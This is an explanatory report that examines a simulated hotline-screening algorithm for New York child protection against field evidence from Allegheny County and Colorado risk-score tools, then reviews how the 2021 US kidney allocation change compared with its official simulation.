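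The check also covers only the part of the simulation that uses real data. Because the researchers calculated reports backwards from entries, any screening and substantiation rates would have produced the same forecast. With a screen-in rate of 90% for long-stay cases instead of 70%, the simulation would have included fewer reports, but the correlations would still have been 0.98 and 0.78. The algorithm's effect depends heavily on those rates, so the forecast's success is only weak evidence that the predicted effect is right.

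### What the algorithm did

The researchers gave each simulated child a profile of two random numbers, which stood in for everything an agency might have on record. Both numbers were centred on 0 for short-stay children and on 1, 2 or 10 for long-stay children, with the same spread. The two groups' profiles overlap heavily at 1, which makes them hard to tell apart, and hardly ever overlap at 10.

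The algorithm was a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The researchers trained it to distinguish children who had entered care from children who had been reported but had not entered. It then replaced the staff's screening decisions, while human investigators still substantiated 70% of long-stay cases and 10% of short-stay ones.

The number of children in care rose at all three levels of difficulty, and it rose most when the two kinds of case were easiest to tell apart. The entries behind that total moved in different directions:

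- **Long stays:** The easier the cases were to tell apart, the more children entered for long stays, and the wider the gap between the numbers of Black and white children.
- **Short stays:** The harder the cases were to tell apart, the more children entered for short stays, and the wider the racial gap among them.

The rise in long stays follows from the assumed rates. Staff screen in 700 of every 1,000 long-stay cases, and 490 of those children enter care. An algorithm that identifies every long-stay case flags all 1,000. Investigators substantiate 70% of them, so 700 children enter care, 43% more than under staff screening.

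A similar calculation gives approximate results for the hardest and easiest cases. It uses the 1,000 long-stay and 12,000 short-stay reports described above and assumes that the algorithm flags any profile more typical of children who entered care than of those who did not. This assumption matches the researchers' settings, although a real logistic regression would give slightly different figures. The last column shows how many children would be in care on a typical day if these results repeated every year, based on the median stays for white 10-year-olds.

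| Who screens | Investigations | Long-stay entries | Short-stay entries | Eventual number in care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,900 | 490 | 120 | 920 |
| Algorithm, hard to tell apart | 3,640 | 530 | 290 | 1,000 |
| Algorithm, easy to tell apart | 1,000 | 700 | 0 | 1,300 |

When the cases are hard to tell apart, the algorithm mistakenly flags about a quarter of the short-stay cases. Total entries are then highest, at about 820, but many of those children soon go home. When the cases are easy to tell apart, there are fewer entries and about half as many investigations as under staff screening, but the number of children in care ends up much higher because every child who enters stays for a long time. The simulation covered only 11 months, so the increases in the paper show only the start of this build-up.

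Du and colleagues conclude that the algorithm reduces short stays and the racial gap in them. By this calculation, their conclusion holds only when the cases are easy to tell apart.

### Racial gaps and biased reporting

The researchers measured racial disparity as the number of Black children entering care minus the number of white children. This difference can grow even if an algorithm treats both groups identically. Suppose 300 Black and 200 white children enter for long stays. If both numbers rise by 43%, to 429 and 286, the gap grows from 100 to 143, but there are still 1.5 times as many Black children as white children.

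The simulation assumes the same profiles and the same rates for long-stay cases for both races, which gives the algorithm no basis for flagging a larger share of one group. As long stays rise in the simulation, the gap between the races widens because entries into foster care are higher overall. The wider gap still means that more Black families lose a child to foster care for a long time.

Biased reporting can change the ratio. To simulate it, the researchers kept the number of Black children entering foster care for short stays constant and lowered the share of their reports that staff screened in. With 120 entries, a screen-in rate of 10% corresponds to 12,000 reports, and a rate of 6% corresponds to 20,000. Staff correctly screen out the additional 8,000, so in this simulated New York, people report Black families too often and hotline staff correct for it.

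The algorithm cannot make up for biased reporting in the same way, because it flags the same share of short-stay profiles whatever the child's race. If the cases are hard to tell apart and it flags 24% of the short-stay profiles, about 290 Black children enter care for short stays with 12,000 reports and about 480 with 20,000. Du and colleagues also found more children in care and a wider racial gap as reporting became more biased. If the algorithm could tell the cases apart perfectly, the extra reports would make no difference, since it would flag none of them.

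Evidence from New York suggests that the concern is realistic. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2024) found that people there report Black families to the hotline at higher rates than white families, and it raised concerns about bias among professionals legally required to report suspected maltreatment. The higher rate doesn't prove bias, because it could partly reflect differences in need. It is also unknown whether hotline staff correct for bias as much as the simulation assumes.

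### Substantiation as a proxy

Du and colleagues trace the problem to training the algorithm to predict substantiation, which they argue makes it reproduce the current system's idea of which children need care. Making it more accurate brings more of those children into care, which conflicts with the Family First Act's aim of keeping them out. They recommend that developers either build in a different idea of who needs care or train their models on something other than substantiation.

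The real tool in Allegheny County had a different target. It predicted whether a court would remove the child from home within two years if staff screened the report in (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018, *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*). The researchers considered removal a good proxy for severe maltreatment, and they wanted an outcome that the staff using the tool did not control. If the tool had predicted substantiation, workers might have substantiated cases because of their high scores, making the tool appear right.

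In the simulation, substantiation and removal are identical targets because every substantiated case leads to foster care. In New York, however, investigators found 45,746 children to be victims of maltreatment in 2024, nearly seven times the number who entered care. A model trained on substantiation would therefore learn to recognize a much larger group of families than one trained on removal.

The meaning of substantiation can also change. Under a law quoted in a New York State Senate bill, investigators needed only "some credible evidence" to substantiate a report until the end of 2021. Investigations begun since then require a "fair preponderance of the evidence", a higher standard. A model trained on older records would predict decisions that investigators might no longer make.

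A better proxy would not necessarily prevent the rise in entries. If all 1,000 long-stay children really were in danger at home, staff would be missing 300 of them, and an algorithm that correctly identified those 300 would increase the number of children in care. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the additional children are often those whom the current system would consider in genuine need. They start from the view, which they attribute to both reformers and abolitionists, that children are better off with their families than in foster care.

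The Allegheny researchers were more worried about missed cases. Of the children whose reports staff screened out between 2010 and 2016, before the county introduced the tool, 53% were reported again within two years. Reviews of the most serious incidents also found that staff had repeatedly screened out calls about many families. Whether a rise in entries is harmful therefore depends on what would have happened to the additional children at home, which the simulation does not cover.

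### Which assumptions matter most

The number of long-stay entries rises only if the algorithm flags more than 70% of long-stay cases, the share that staff already screen in. Two technical choices strongly influenced how many it flagged. In the worked example, only 610 of 13,000 reports, or about 5%, lead to foster care. The researchers balanced the training data by discarding most of the reports that did not lead to foster care. They also left the decision threshold at its default, normally a probability of 50%, because they considered changing it a value judgment outside their focus.

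With balanced data, a score of 50% corresponds to a real probability of only about 5%, so the algorithm flags almost anyone whose risk is above average. Without balancing, it might have flagged very few children. No child in the simulation has more than a 49% chance of entering care, so a model that estimated those chances perfectly would never give a score of 50%. A real logistic regression would put some long-stay cases slightly above the threshold, but probably not the 70% needed to increase entries. Balancing the data, which many developers treat as routine, could therefore reverse the direction of the main result.

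Leaving out the balancing would not always have this effect. Allegheny's developers trained their models only on cases that staff had screened in. In the simulation, 70% of long-stay children in that group enter care, well above the default threshold. An algorithm trained only on screened-in cases would therefore flag nearly all of these children if they were easy to recognize.

The most useful rerun would try a range of thresholds and report the numbers of investigations and entries at each. When the cases are easy to tell apart, an agency that kept its 1,900 investigations would cover all 1,000 long-stay cases and 900 short-stay ones. About 790 children would enter care, compared with 610 under the staff's decisions. If the agency investigated only 700 cases, all long-stay, it would cut investigations by 63% without adding anyone to care: 490 children would enter for long stays, the same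 number as under the staff, and none for short stays. Allegheny County's original threshold flagged the riskiest 15% of calls, so the county chose how many families to flag and did not rely on a default.

#### How many cases staff already investigate

The size of the increase depends on the assumption that staff screen in 70% of long-stay cases. If they screened in 90%, an algorithm that flagged every case could raise long-stay entries by at most 11%, and if they screened in 95%, by about 5%. The researchers varied the screening rate for short-stay cases involving Black children but kept the long-stay rate fixed.

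The 70% figure may well be too low for New York. In the worked example, the assumed rates imply that staff screen in only about 15% of all reports. The national figure is 47.1%, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), and New York's is higher still. An NYC Family Policy Project analysis, described in the Urban Justice Center's *NY state child abuse hotline shortfalls lead to unnecessary investigations* (2024), found that the state's hotline closes only about a quarter of calls. Staff reject 12% of calls using their own judgment. Their discretion is limited because state law, as quoted in another New York State Senate bill, requires them to pass on any allegation that could reasonably constitute a report.

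If the hotline turns away so few calls, it probably turns away an even smaller share of the serious ones. An algorithm could then add only a few long-stay cases, and it might mainly reduce the number of investigations. That would matter to many families, since nearly 80% of investigations in New York City in 2023 did not substantiate the report. Rerunning the simulation with screening rates closer to New York's would show how much of the predicted increase remains.

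#### What happens after screening

In their simulation, Du and colleagues assume that investigators would substantiate 70% of long-stay cases however many they received. They acknowledge that screening in more cases could lower that rate. The 300 cases that staff had screened out may have had weaker evidence than the 700 they screened in. If investigators substantiated only 35% of those 300, 595 children would enter care and the increase would be 21%.

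According to the Center for New York City Affairs' *Watching the Numbers 2025* (2025), investigators in the city substantiated 22.6% of reports in the 2024 fiscal year, down from roughly 35 to 40% in the decade before the pandemic. The stricter standard of proof may explain part of this decline, so the decline isn't evidence that the substantiation rate depends on the number of cases. The researchers could test that possibility by rerunning the simulation with a lower rate for the additional cases.

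Human judgment would also weaken the effect. In Allegheny, as Chouldechova and colleagues note, supervisors could override even the screen-ins that the county called "mandatory." If New York's staff followed the algorithm in half of the long-stay cases they would otherwise have screened out, the increase would again be 21%. A rerun of the simulation could vary that share from 0% to 100%. It should also let staff reject some of the short-stay cases that the algorithm flagged by mistake, which would lower the number of short stays.

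Judges could reduce the increase in long stays further by leaving more children at home. To cancel it completely, they and the agency would have to keep 210 of the 700 children, or 30%, out of care. The Family First Act funds services meant to keep children at home, but the simulation doesn't include such help after a substantiated report. Adding a removal step with a fixed rate would not change the percentage increase. A more informative rerun would lower the removal rate as prevention services expanded, to show how effective those services would need to be to cancel the increase.

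#### Room in the system

The simulated foster care system always has room for another child. Real systems have a limited number of beds, foster families and caseworkers, so entries and exits may depend on one another. In *Foster Care Dynamics and System Science*, Wulczyn and Halloran (2017) counted every admission to and discharge from group and residential care in one medium-sized US state over about 15 years, roughly 25,000 of each. Weekly admissions and discharges moved together, which is consistent with a limited supply of beds. According to *Research Update*, a summary from Chapin Hall, the research centre behind the study, discharges tended to follow admissions and vice versa. The researchers did not count the beds, and the pattern was weaker for placements with foster families and relatives than for group care.

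If New York has similar limits, the number of children in care would rise by less than the simulation predicts, because a full system would send some children home sooner or admit fewer. A rerun could make the entry rate and length of stay depend on how many places are free. It would need to report entries and exits as well as the total, because the number in care could stay stable even as more children were removed from their families and some went home before it was safe.

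## What happened when child protection agencies used risk scores

Agencies in Pennsylvania and Colorado have given hotline staff the kind of score that Du and colleagues simulated, and the predicted trade-off has mostly not appeared. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, some studies found that the racial gap in investigations narrowed, while others found that it stayed about the same. The share of reports that staff investigated changed little. In a randomized trial in Colorado, children had fewer hospital visits for injuries when staff could see a score, and staff did not open more investigations. There is less evidence on foster care itself, because none of these studies tracked the number of children in care over time.

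### How the Allegheny tool works

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Hotline staff could already look up a family's history in a county database, but they had little guidance on how to use it, and the county couldn't tell whether they had looked. The tool uses those records, which include earlier reports and contact with courts and jails, to score each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of being removed from home within two years. It does not use race as an input. Until November 2018, the score also reflected the chance of another report if staff did not investigate. Staff see the highest score of any child in the household.

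State law requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse as the law defines it, so the tool can affect the decision to investigate only for other reports, which mostly concern neglect. If a report scores 18 or more and involves a child aged 16 or under, staff see a high-risk notice instead of a number, and the default is to investigate, though a supervisor can override it. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that supervisors overrode this default for 21% of the children it covered in the tool's first two years. The investigators who visit the home don't see the score.

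### Racial gaps before and after

The largest evaluation is *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects, and have interests in a data analytics company. The study covers 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 that staff were free to screen out. About half involved a Black child, in a county where 13.5% of the population is Black.

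The researchers compared the change in outcomes for reports involving Black children with the change for reports involving white children, either alone or with children of other races. Anything that affected both groups equally cancels out. The comparison assumes that the gap between the groups would have stayed the same without the tool, which would be wrong if, for example, the county had started another equity programme in 2016.

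For removals, the researchers could relax that assumption by using abuse reports as a second comparison. Staff investigated those reports regardless of the score, both before and after 2016, so a general change in how the county treated Black families should have shown up there too.

| Outcome | Black-white gap before | Reduction | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 10.9 points | 3.3 points | 31% |
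| Investigation, adjusted for score and type of report | 6.4 points | 3.1 points | 48% |
| Investigation, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 points | 6.0 points | 65% |
| Removal of a child within three months | 3.5 points | 1.7 points | 48% |

The result for removals is significant only at the 10% level. Its 95% range runs from a reduction of about 3.5 points to practically no change. Without the abuse reports, the estimated reduction is 1.9 points. That estimate is more precise but more vulnerable to other changes in the county.

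The gap in investigations narrowed sharply in the year the county introduced the tool, then partly returned. The reduction lasted among reports with the highest scores. The default mostly covers those reports, so it may have mattered more than the score.

### How the gap narrowed

A default to investigate high-scoring families can narrow the racial gap in investigation rates even though it applies to all of them equally. Suppose staff would investigate 70% of high-scoring Black families and 60% of high-scoring white families. If the default reverses half of the decisions not to investigate, the rates rise to 85% and 80%. The gap falls from 10 points to 5 because staff had screened out a larger share of white families, so their rate rises more.

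Something like this seems to have happened in Allegheny. Investigations rose among the highest-scoring reports, especially for white families. Across all scores, though, the unadjusted investigation rate fell by about 4 percentage points for Black families and by less than 1 point for white families. The overall gap therefore narrowed mainly because staff investigated fewer Black families with lower scores.

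Rittenhouse and colleagues also measured mistakes. They counted a case as missed if staff screened out the report and a child entered foster care within six months. They counted an investigation as a false positive if no child entered foster care in that time or, under a second definition, if investigators substantiated no allegations. The figures below, including the false positives in the last two rows, are shares of all reports in the group.

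| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Investigated, no foster care | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, nothing substantiated | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Missed cases fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. The researchers interpret the larger percentage fall for white children as evidence that the tool led staff to investigate more high-risk white families. But the number of missed cases fell by almost the same amount in both groups, about 3 per 1,000 reports, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. The change in investigations at the highest scores is better evidence.

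Despite the overall improvement, more investigations of the highest-scoring reports ended without a child entering foster care. Some of those families may have received help that kept them together, while others may have had an intrusive visit they didn't need. Under the second definition, false positives fell at every level of risk. The researchers argue that the benefits probably outweighed the harm, since a missed case can leave a child in serious danger.

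Screeners also became more alike in how often they investigated Black families compared with white families. Among 29 screeners who worked both before and after the change, several had initially investigated Black families far more often, and such large differences became less common.

### Unwarranted disparity

A racial gap in investigation rates may reflect only a difference in risk. Suppose staff investigate 80% of reported children who would otherwise come to serious harm and 40% of all other reported children, regardless of race. If 10% of the Black children and 5% of the white children are in the first group, staff will investigate 44% of the Black children and 42% of the white children, a gap due entirely to the difference in risk.

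An *unwarranted disparity* is a gap that remains between children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Rittenhouse and colleagues approximated that potential by whether a child would enter foster care within six months if staff screened out the report. This outcome is unknown when staff did investigate the family, so the researchers could only calculate a range for the disparity. It was between 8.8 and 10.4 percentage points before the tool and between 6.2 and 7.2 afterwards. The reduction was largest among children with the highest scores.

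By this measure, most of the original gap was unwarranted, partly because children rarely enter foster care within six months. As in the example, even a twofold difference in a rare outcome can explain only a small gap. Staff may also have good reasons to investigate a family whose child never needs foster care, which would make the true unwarranted disparity smaller than measured. But if courts remove Black children more readily than white children in equal danger, the proxy overstates Black children's risk and understates the unwarranted disparity.

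A tool for screening hotline calls can address only part of the racial disparity in foster care placement. In Michigan, according to research that Rittenhouse and colleagues cite, calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Call screeners' decisions accounted for at most 19% of that difference, and most of the rest came from decisions during investigations.

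### A randomized trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* reports an experiment that Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022, covering 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. A computer randomly assigned whether staff could see each household's score, and the assignment still applied if someone reported the household again. Vaithianathan and colleagues had built this tool too, and it also predicted removal on a scale from 1 to 20. But the county set no default action for any score, and teams of about five people made decisions together.

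Staff investigated about 30% of reports, and seeing the scores did not increase that share. Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, from 0.17 to 0.13 per child. The estimate is uncertain (*p* = 0.068), with a 95% range from about 43% fewer visits to 2% more. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). These outcomes are more convincing than removals or repeat reports because hospitals record them independently of the agency.

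The improvement seems to come from better choices about whom to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 6% of the children they visited when staff had no score, and about 11% when they had one. Meeting notes suggest this is because the score already summarized the family's history, and teams that had it were more likely to mention siblings, custody and recent changes. Most of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

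The trial also suggests that showing staff a risk score can reduce unnecessary scrutiny of Black families. When staff couldn't see the scores, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores, a gap that nearly disappeared when they could see them. But the trial included only 170 Black children, 4% of the total, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Across all Black children, investigations fell by an estimated 13 percentage points, but that estimate is imprecise.

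Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring an investigation by default for the highest scores would have added little. Among children who scored 20 and whose reports staff screened out, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when staff had no score, but only 0.1 above when they had one. Staff with scores were already finding many of the children whom a default would have caught. In Allegheny, the default appears to have caused much of the change, so the best design may depend on how an agency makes decisions.

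A second Colorado trial, in Douglas County, shows that a score can have little effect without a default. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of meetings about 207 reports, some of which had a score available. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores but mostly disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they often said it relied too heavily on the past. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision.

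### If the algorithm had decided alone

Other researchers who studied Allegheny's early data found little or no change in the racial gap. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reported that staff investigated 68% of reports involving Black children and 59% of other reports before the tool, and 62% and 53% afterwards, a gap of nine points both times. Cheng and colleagues found that the gap fell from 11.3 points to 9. After the county sent them corrected data, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reported a much smaller change, from 7.8 points to 7.1.

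These studies cover a shorter period than Rittenhouse and colleagues' study, and they don't count the same reports. Staff investigated about 60% of the reports in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* but only 44% of those in the larger study. Such choices can affect the results. In the original data, investigations appeared to rise by about 10 percentage points after 2016, but in the corrected data they did not rise noticeably. The correction also reversed a finding that the algorithm was more accurate than staff. It is therefore hard to say how much the gap narrowed, though none of the studies found that it widened.

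The county also commissioned an independent evaluation, which Cheng and colleagues summarize. It found a smaller racial gap in investigations but possibly a larger racial gap in accuracy.

The results differ for a hypothetical policy of investigating every report that scored 15 or more, which Stapleton and colleagues compared with what staff actually did.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
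|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Algorithm alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The gap is wider partly because this policy would have investigated more children overall. But *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that, with the number of investigations held constant, the algorithm would still have selected 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of others for investigation, a gap of 15 points.

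A score can therefore narrow or widen the gap between the rates at which staff investigate Black and white families. It can narrow the gap by leading staff to treat families with the same score more alike. But Black families in Allegheny have higher scores on average, so following the score more closely widens the gap. In practice, the narrowing effect was at least as strong as the widening effect, because staff often departed from the score.

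They did so partly because they knew things about the current report that the score left out. In a blog post, GroupLens (2022), a research lab at the University of Minnesota, describes a worker who disregarded a parent's ten-year-old prison record because the worker considered it irrelevant to the current concern. Workers could also catch errors. In 2016 and 2017, a software fault gave some families the wrong score. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, staff investigated high-risk families at about the same rate even when the fault had removed the high-risk notice.

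Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with an algorithm acting alone purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to replace its staff. That is a fair objection to judging Allegheny by it, but the comparison is still useful to an agency considering automation. The Colorado trial had a similar result, in that an algorithm acting alone would have selected more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than staff did without a score.

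### Objections and withdrawals

An American Civil Liberties Union survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) found that 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare by 2021. The paper also describes research on families who had experienced excessive surveillance and arbitrary decisions, and who risked having those decisions built into tools like Allegheny's. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, an advocacy group, worries that agencies may eventually automate screening, for example to save money. In *Calculated Risks*, Washington (2026) argues that a model used by New York City's child protection agency draws on data already shaped by racial inequality.

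Families' views are more mixed than these objections suggest. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that families and child welfare workers in research on affected communities saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of algorithms.

An Associated Press investigation publicized the finding that Allegheny's algorithm flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for "mandatory" investigation. In the corrected data, it flagged 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. Oregon's human services department stopped using its own algorithm in 2022 after similar concerns, and California abandoned plans for one partly for the same reason. Both states were responding to a possible effect on Black families, so their decisions are not evidence that the gap had widened. Interest in these tools has continued, and the think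 tank FREOPP cites a 2026 federal issue brief on how predictive models could improve child safety.

In *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, Eiermann (2024) studied more than a million investigations in 121 counties, where agencies used risk scores after an investigation had begun. Once the tools were in use, investigators confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children, but more often among poor and high-risk children. The tools did not reduce the chance that investigators would confirm maltreatment again later. An agency that tracked only racial disparities would have seen an improvement and missed the increased intervention in poor families.

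### Why the New York forecast differed

Du and colleagues forecast more children in foster care and a wider racial gap. In Allegheny, the unadjusted estimates from Rittenhouse and colleagues imply that removals within three months were about 0.5 per 100 reports higher for white families and about 1.4 per 100 lower for Black families in the three years after July 2016 than from January 2015 to July 2016. Since the two groups appeared in the data a similar number of times, removals per report probably fell slightly overall. This is evidence against a large increase, but it doesn't fully test the forecast, which also depends on the number of reports and how long children stay in care.

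The biggest difference is that the simulated algorithm made every screening decision. The closest comparison in Allegheny is the hypothetical policy of letting the algorithm decide alone, which would also have widened the gap. The forecast and the field results are compatible because they concern different ways of using a score.

Staff also changed their decisions much less than the simulation assumed. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the share of the highest-risk reports that staff investigated rose from 65% to 77%. In the simulation, the share of long-stay cases investigated could rise from 70% to 100%, which would increase long-stay entries by 43%. High-risk reports and long-stay cases differ, but by the same arithmetic the smaller rise would increase long-stay entries by only about 18%. Even that may be too high, because the simulation kept the substantiation rate fixed, whereas in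 Allegheny more of the high-risk investigations ended without foster care.

The county also had limited capacity. As staff investigated more of the highest-risk reports, the share of other reports they investigated fell from 61% to 49% in the same study. Some of the families they no longer visited might otherwise have lost a child to foster care. The simulation had no such limit, so where the two kinds of case were hard to tell apart, the algorithm could add investigations without dropping others.

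Finally, the simulated hotline staff had no racial bias for the algorithm to correct. They treated long-stay cases the same regardless of race, and in some versions they compensated for other people's biased reporting. Replacing them could only preserve the racial gap or make it worse. Allegheny's staff, by contrast, had been more likely to investigate Black families than white families at the same level of risk, so a score could improve on their decisions. The New York simulation might have forecast a narrower gap if it had started from a similar bias, at least in a version where staff kept the final say.

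Allegheny's results may not last if staff come to rely on the score more. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made these decisions before the hotline adopted the tool. As those senior workers leave, an agency's decisions could move closer to what the algorithm alone would decide, even if the tool and the rules stay the same.

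## Sharing donated kidneys more widely in the United States

In March 2021, the US kidney transplant system began offering kidneys from deceased donors over wider areas, so that patients' chances would depend less on where they lived. More transplants took place afterwards, but the share of recovered kidneys that nobody received also rose, from 21% to about 25%. The new rule probably accounts for about a third of that increase. Kidneys also took longer to place, and the organizations that place them began to skip patients on the ranked list more often. By 2024, more than a fifth of transplants from deceased donors went to someone out of turn. These departures from the list have raised concerns about fairness, whereas in Allegheny County, hotline staff's frequent departures from the risk score kept the racial gap narrower than the algorithm alone would have made it.

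### How a kidney reaches a patient

When someone dies and donates a kidney, a regional organ procurement organization has to find a recipient. A computer ranks the compatible patients on the waiting list. Patients rank higher the longer they have waited or been on dialysis, and some groups get extra priority, including children and people whose antibodies rule out most donors. The organization offers the kidney to patients in that order, and each patient's hospital decides whether to accept it. The hospital may refuse because the patient is too ill that day or the surgeons doubt the kidney's quality.

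Refusals were common long before 2021. *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes* (Husain, King and colleagues, 2019) found that hospitals had turned down 84% of transplanted kidneys for at least one patient before accepting them for another. Patients who died waiting had received a median of 16 offers, compared with 17 for patients who received a deceased donor's kidney.

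Each refusal takes time, and a kidney deteriorates outside the body even when chilled. Punjala, Logan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Cold Ischemia Time on Allograft Survival and Policy*, studied about 160,000 transplants. Half of the kidneys kept cold for about 4 hours were still working after roughly 12.5 years, compared with 10.5 years for those kept cold for 36 hours. After adjusting for differences between donors and patients, they found that kidneys transplanted after 32 to 36 hours were 10% more likely to fail than those transplanted after 16 to 20. For kidneys of middling quality, each extra hour raised the risk of failure by about 0.5%. A delay of an hour or two therefore does little harm to any one patient, but when many hospitals refuse a kidney, the delay can be much longer.

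### Why the old boundaries had to go

Until 2021, procurement organizations offered most kidneys first to patients at hospitals in the same *donation service area*, then to the surrounding region and then to the whole country. The 57 areas marked where each organization had to recover organs, and were not drawn to balance the supply of kidneys with the number of patients. *Elimination of DSA and Region from Kidney Allocation Policy* (Castro, 2019), a briefing for the board of the national transplant network, reports an estimated median wait of 1.3 years in some places and 10.5 years in parts of California. It also reports that transplant rates differed between areas by a factor of 10 to 20, and that differences between patients did not explain the gap.

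Federal regulations say that a patient's place of residence should not affect who receives an organ, except where other requirements make that necessary. Those requirements include avoiding wasted organs and placing organs efficiently, so the regulations allowed for the possibility that wider sharing might undermine these goals. In 2017 Miriam Holman sued the federal health department because her address had put her at a disadvantage for a lung transplant (Cron, Husain and colleagues, 2023, *Increased volume of organ offers and decreased efficiency of kidney placement*). The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees the network, concluded that the regulations could not justify using service areas to allocate organs. The network's kidney committee therefore had to choose a replacement for service areas.

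The committee chose a circle with a radius of 250 nautical miles (about 290 ordinary miles) around the donor's hospital. With some exceptions, such as patients who are extremely hard to match, everyone inside the circle comes before everyone outside it. Patients inside also receive points for being close, which fall steadily from two at the donor's hospital to zero at the edge of the circle. Each point counts as much as a year of waiting, so a patient at the donor's hospital who has waited four years ranks above an otherwise similar patient at the edge who has waited five and a half.

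The original proposal used a circle of 500 nautical miles. Eight of the network's 11 regions opposed it when the committee asked for comments in 2019. The American Society of Transplantation warned that sharing kidneys so widely could keep them in cold storage longer and cause more of them to start working slowly or go unused. Other critics predicted that kidneys would go to hospitals with stricter standards, which would refuse the less attractive ones and delay them. The committee halved the radius in response. Many people had therefore foreseen the side effects that followed, although nobody had a good estimate of their size.

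### What the official simulation predicted

The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses transplant data for the government, simulated the old rule and several alternatives ten times each. It forecast that the 250-mile circle would reduce the transplant rate from 0.118 to 0.116 per patient per year, a drop of just under 2%. The committee considered this negligible and said it did not expect the total number of transplants to change. Deaths on the waiting list rose from 5,237 to 5,261 in the simulation, a difference well within the variation between runs.

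The simulation also predicted a fairer distribution. Castro reports that "a large fixed circle" would reduce the variation in transplant rates across the country by about 70%. That figure may be for the 500-mile circle, but the committee saw only a marginal difference in equity between the two circles. Children, patients with many antibodies, people on Medicaid and those who had spent more than five years on dialysis would all gain. Patients outside big cities would receive slightly fewer transplants, which would bring their rate closer to that of city patients.

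### What the simulation held fixed

The simulation forecasts who receives each kidney using a rule for when hospitals accept an offer. The registry estimated that rule from offers made in 2017, so simulated hospitals kept behaving as they had under the old system. The New York foster care simulation similarly kept the substantiation rate the same regardless of how many cases investigators received.

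In the first round of simulations, hospitals were more likely to accept a kidney if the patient was in the donor's service area, as real hospitals had been. Wider sharing meant fewer local offers, so the simulated hospitals refused more often and transplants fell. The registry found that the preference for local kidneys was the main reason, and that patient characteristics such as time on dialysis contributed less. It removed both from the acceptance rule, so in the second round, which the committee used for its decision, acceptance depended only on the donor.

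The registry had reasons for this. Under the old system, a kidney from elsewhere usually arrived after the hospitals near the donor had turned it down. If those refusals, rather than the distance, made hospitals wary, their reluctance might disappear under the new rule. The acceptance data also covered only kidneys that some hospital had eventually accepted, so they did not show why others went unused. The simulation counted a kidney as unused after 200 refusals. The registry considered any estimate of total transplants from this model "difficult and fraught."

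Even so, with those factors removed, the simulation could no longer show hospitals refusing kidneys because they came from further away. This is partly why it forecast almost no change in transplants.

The simulation counted refusals but not the time they took. After 60 patients' offers have ended in refusal over 30 hours, a real kidney may be close to useless, but a simulated one still has 140 chances left. The simulation also could not determine whether a kidney would travel by road or by air, and it did not include the staff who have to make, review and answer the offers. Castro acknowledges that it could not predict how hospitals would change their behaviour. The committee used it to judge the direction of change, and relied on its members' experience and the public comments for the rest.

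### What followed

*Eliminate Use of DSA and Region from Kidney Allocation* (Bradbrook, Dolan and colleagues, 2023), the network's official evaluation, compares the two years before the change with the two years after it. The table shows its results beside the forecasts in Castro's briefing, with a dash where the briefing gave no forecast.

| | Simulated, old rule | Simulated, circles | Actual, before | Actual, after |
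|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median distance (nautical miles) | 57 | 126 | 71 | 120 |
| Kidneys going further than 250 nautical miles | 18% | 10% | 21% | 15% |
| Median hours in the cold | – | – | 17.2 | 19.5 |
| Patients needing dialysis soon after the transplant | – | – | 29.2% | 32.9% |
| Recovered kidneys not used | – | – | 21.1% | 26.0% |

The simulation predicted travel well because distance depends mostly on geography and the order of the list. It did not cover the outcomes that got worse. First-year survival after a transplant did not change for patients or their new kidneys.

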